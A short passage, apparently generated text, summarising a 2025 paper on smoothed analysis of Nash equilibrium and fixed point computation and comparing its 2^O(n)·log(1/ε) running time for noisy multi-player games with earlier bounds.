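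Noise can still speed up exponential algorithms. *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (Attias, Dagan and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for noisy games with any fixed number of players. It finds an ε-approximate equilibrium using, on average, 2^O(n) · log(1/ε) calculations of expected payoffs. An earlier method for arbitrary games takes time n^O(n) · log(1/ε). For two players, known algorithms already find exact equilibria in time 2^O(n) without noise.
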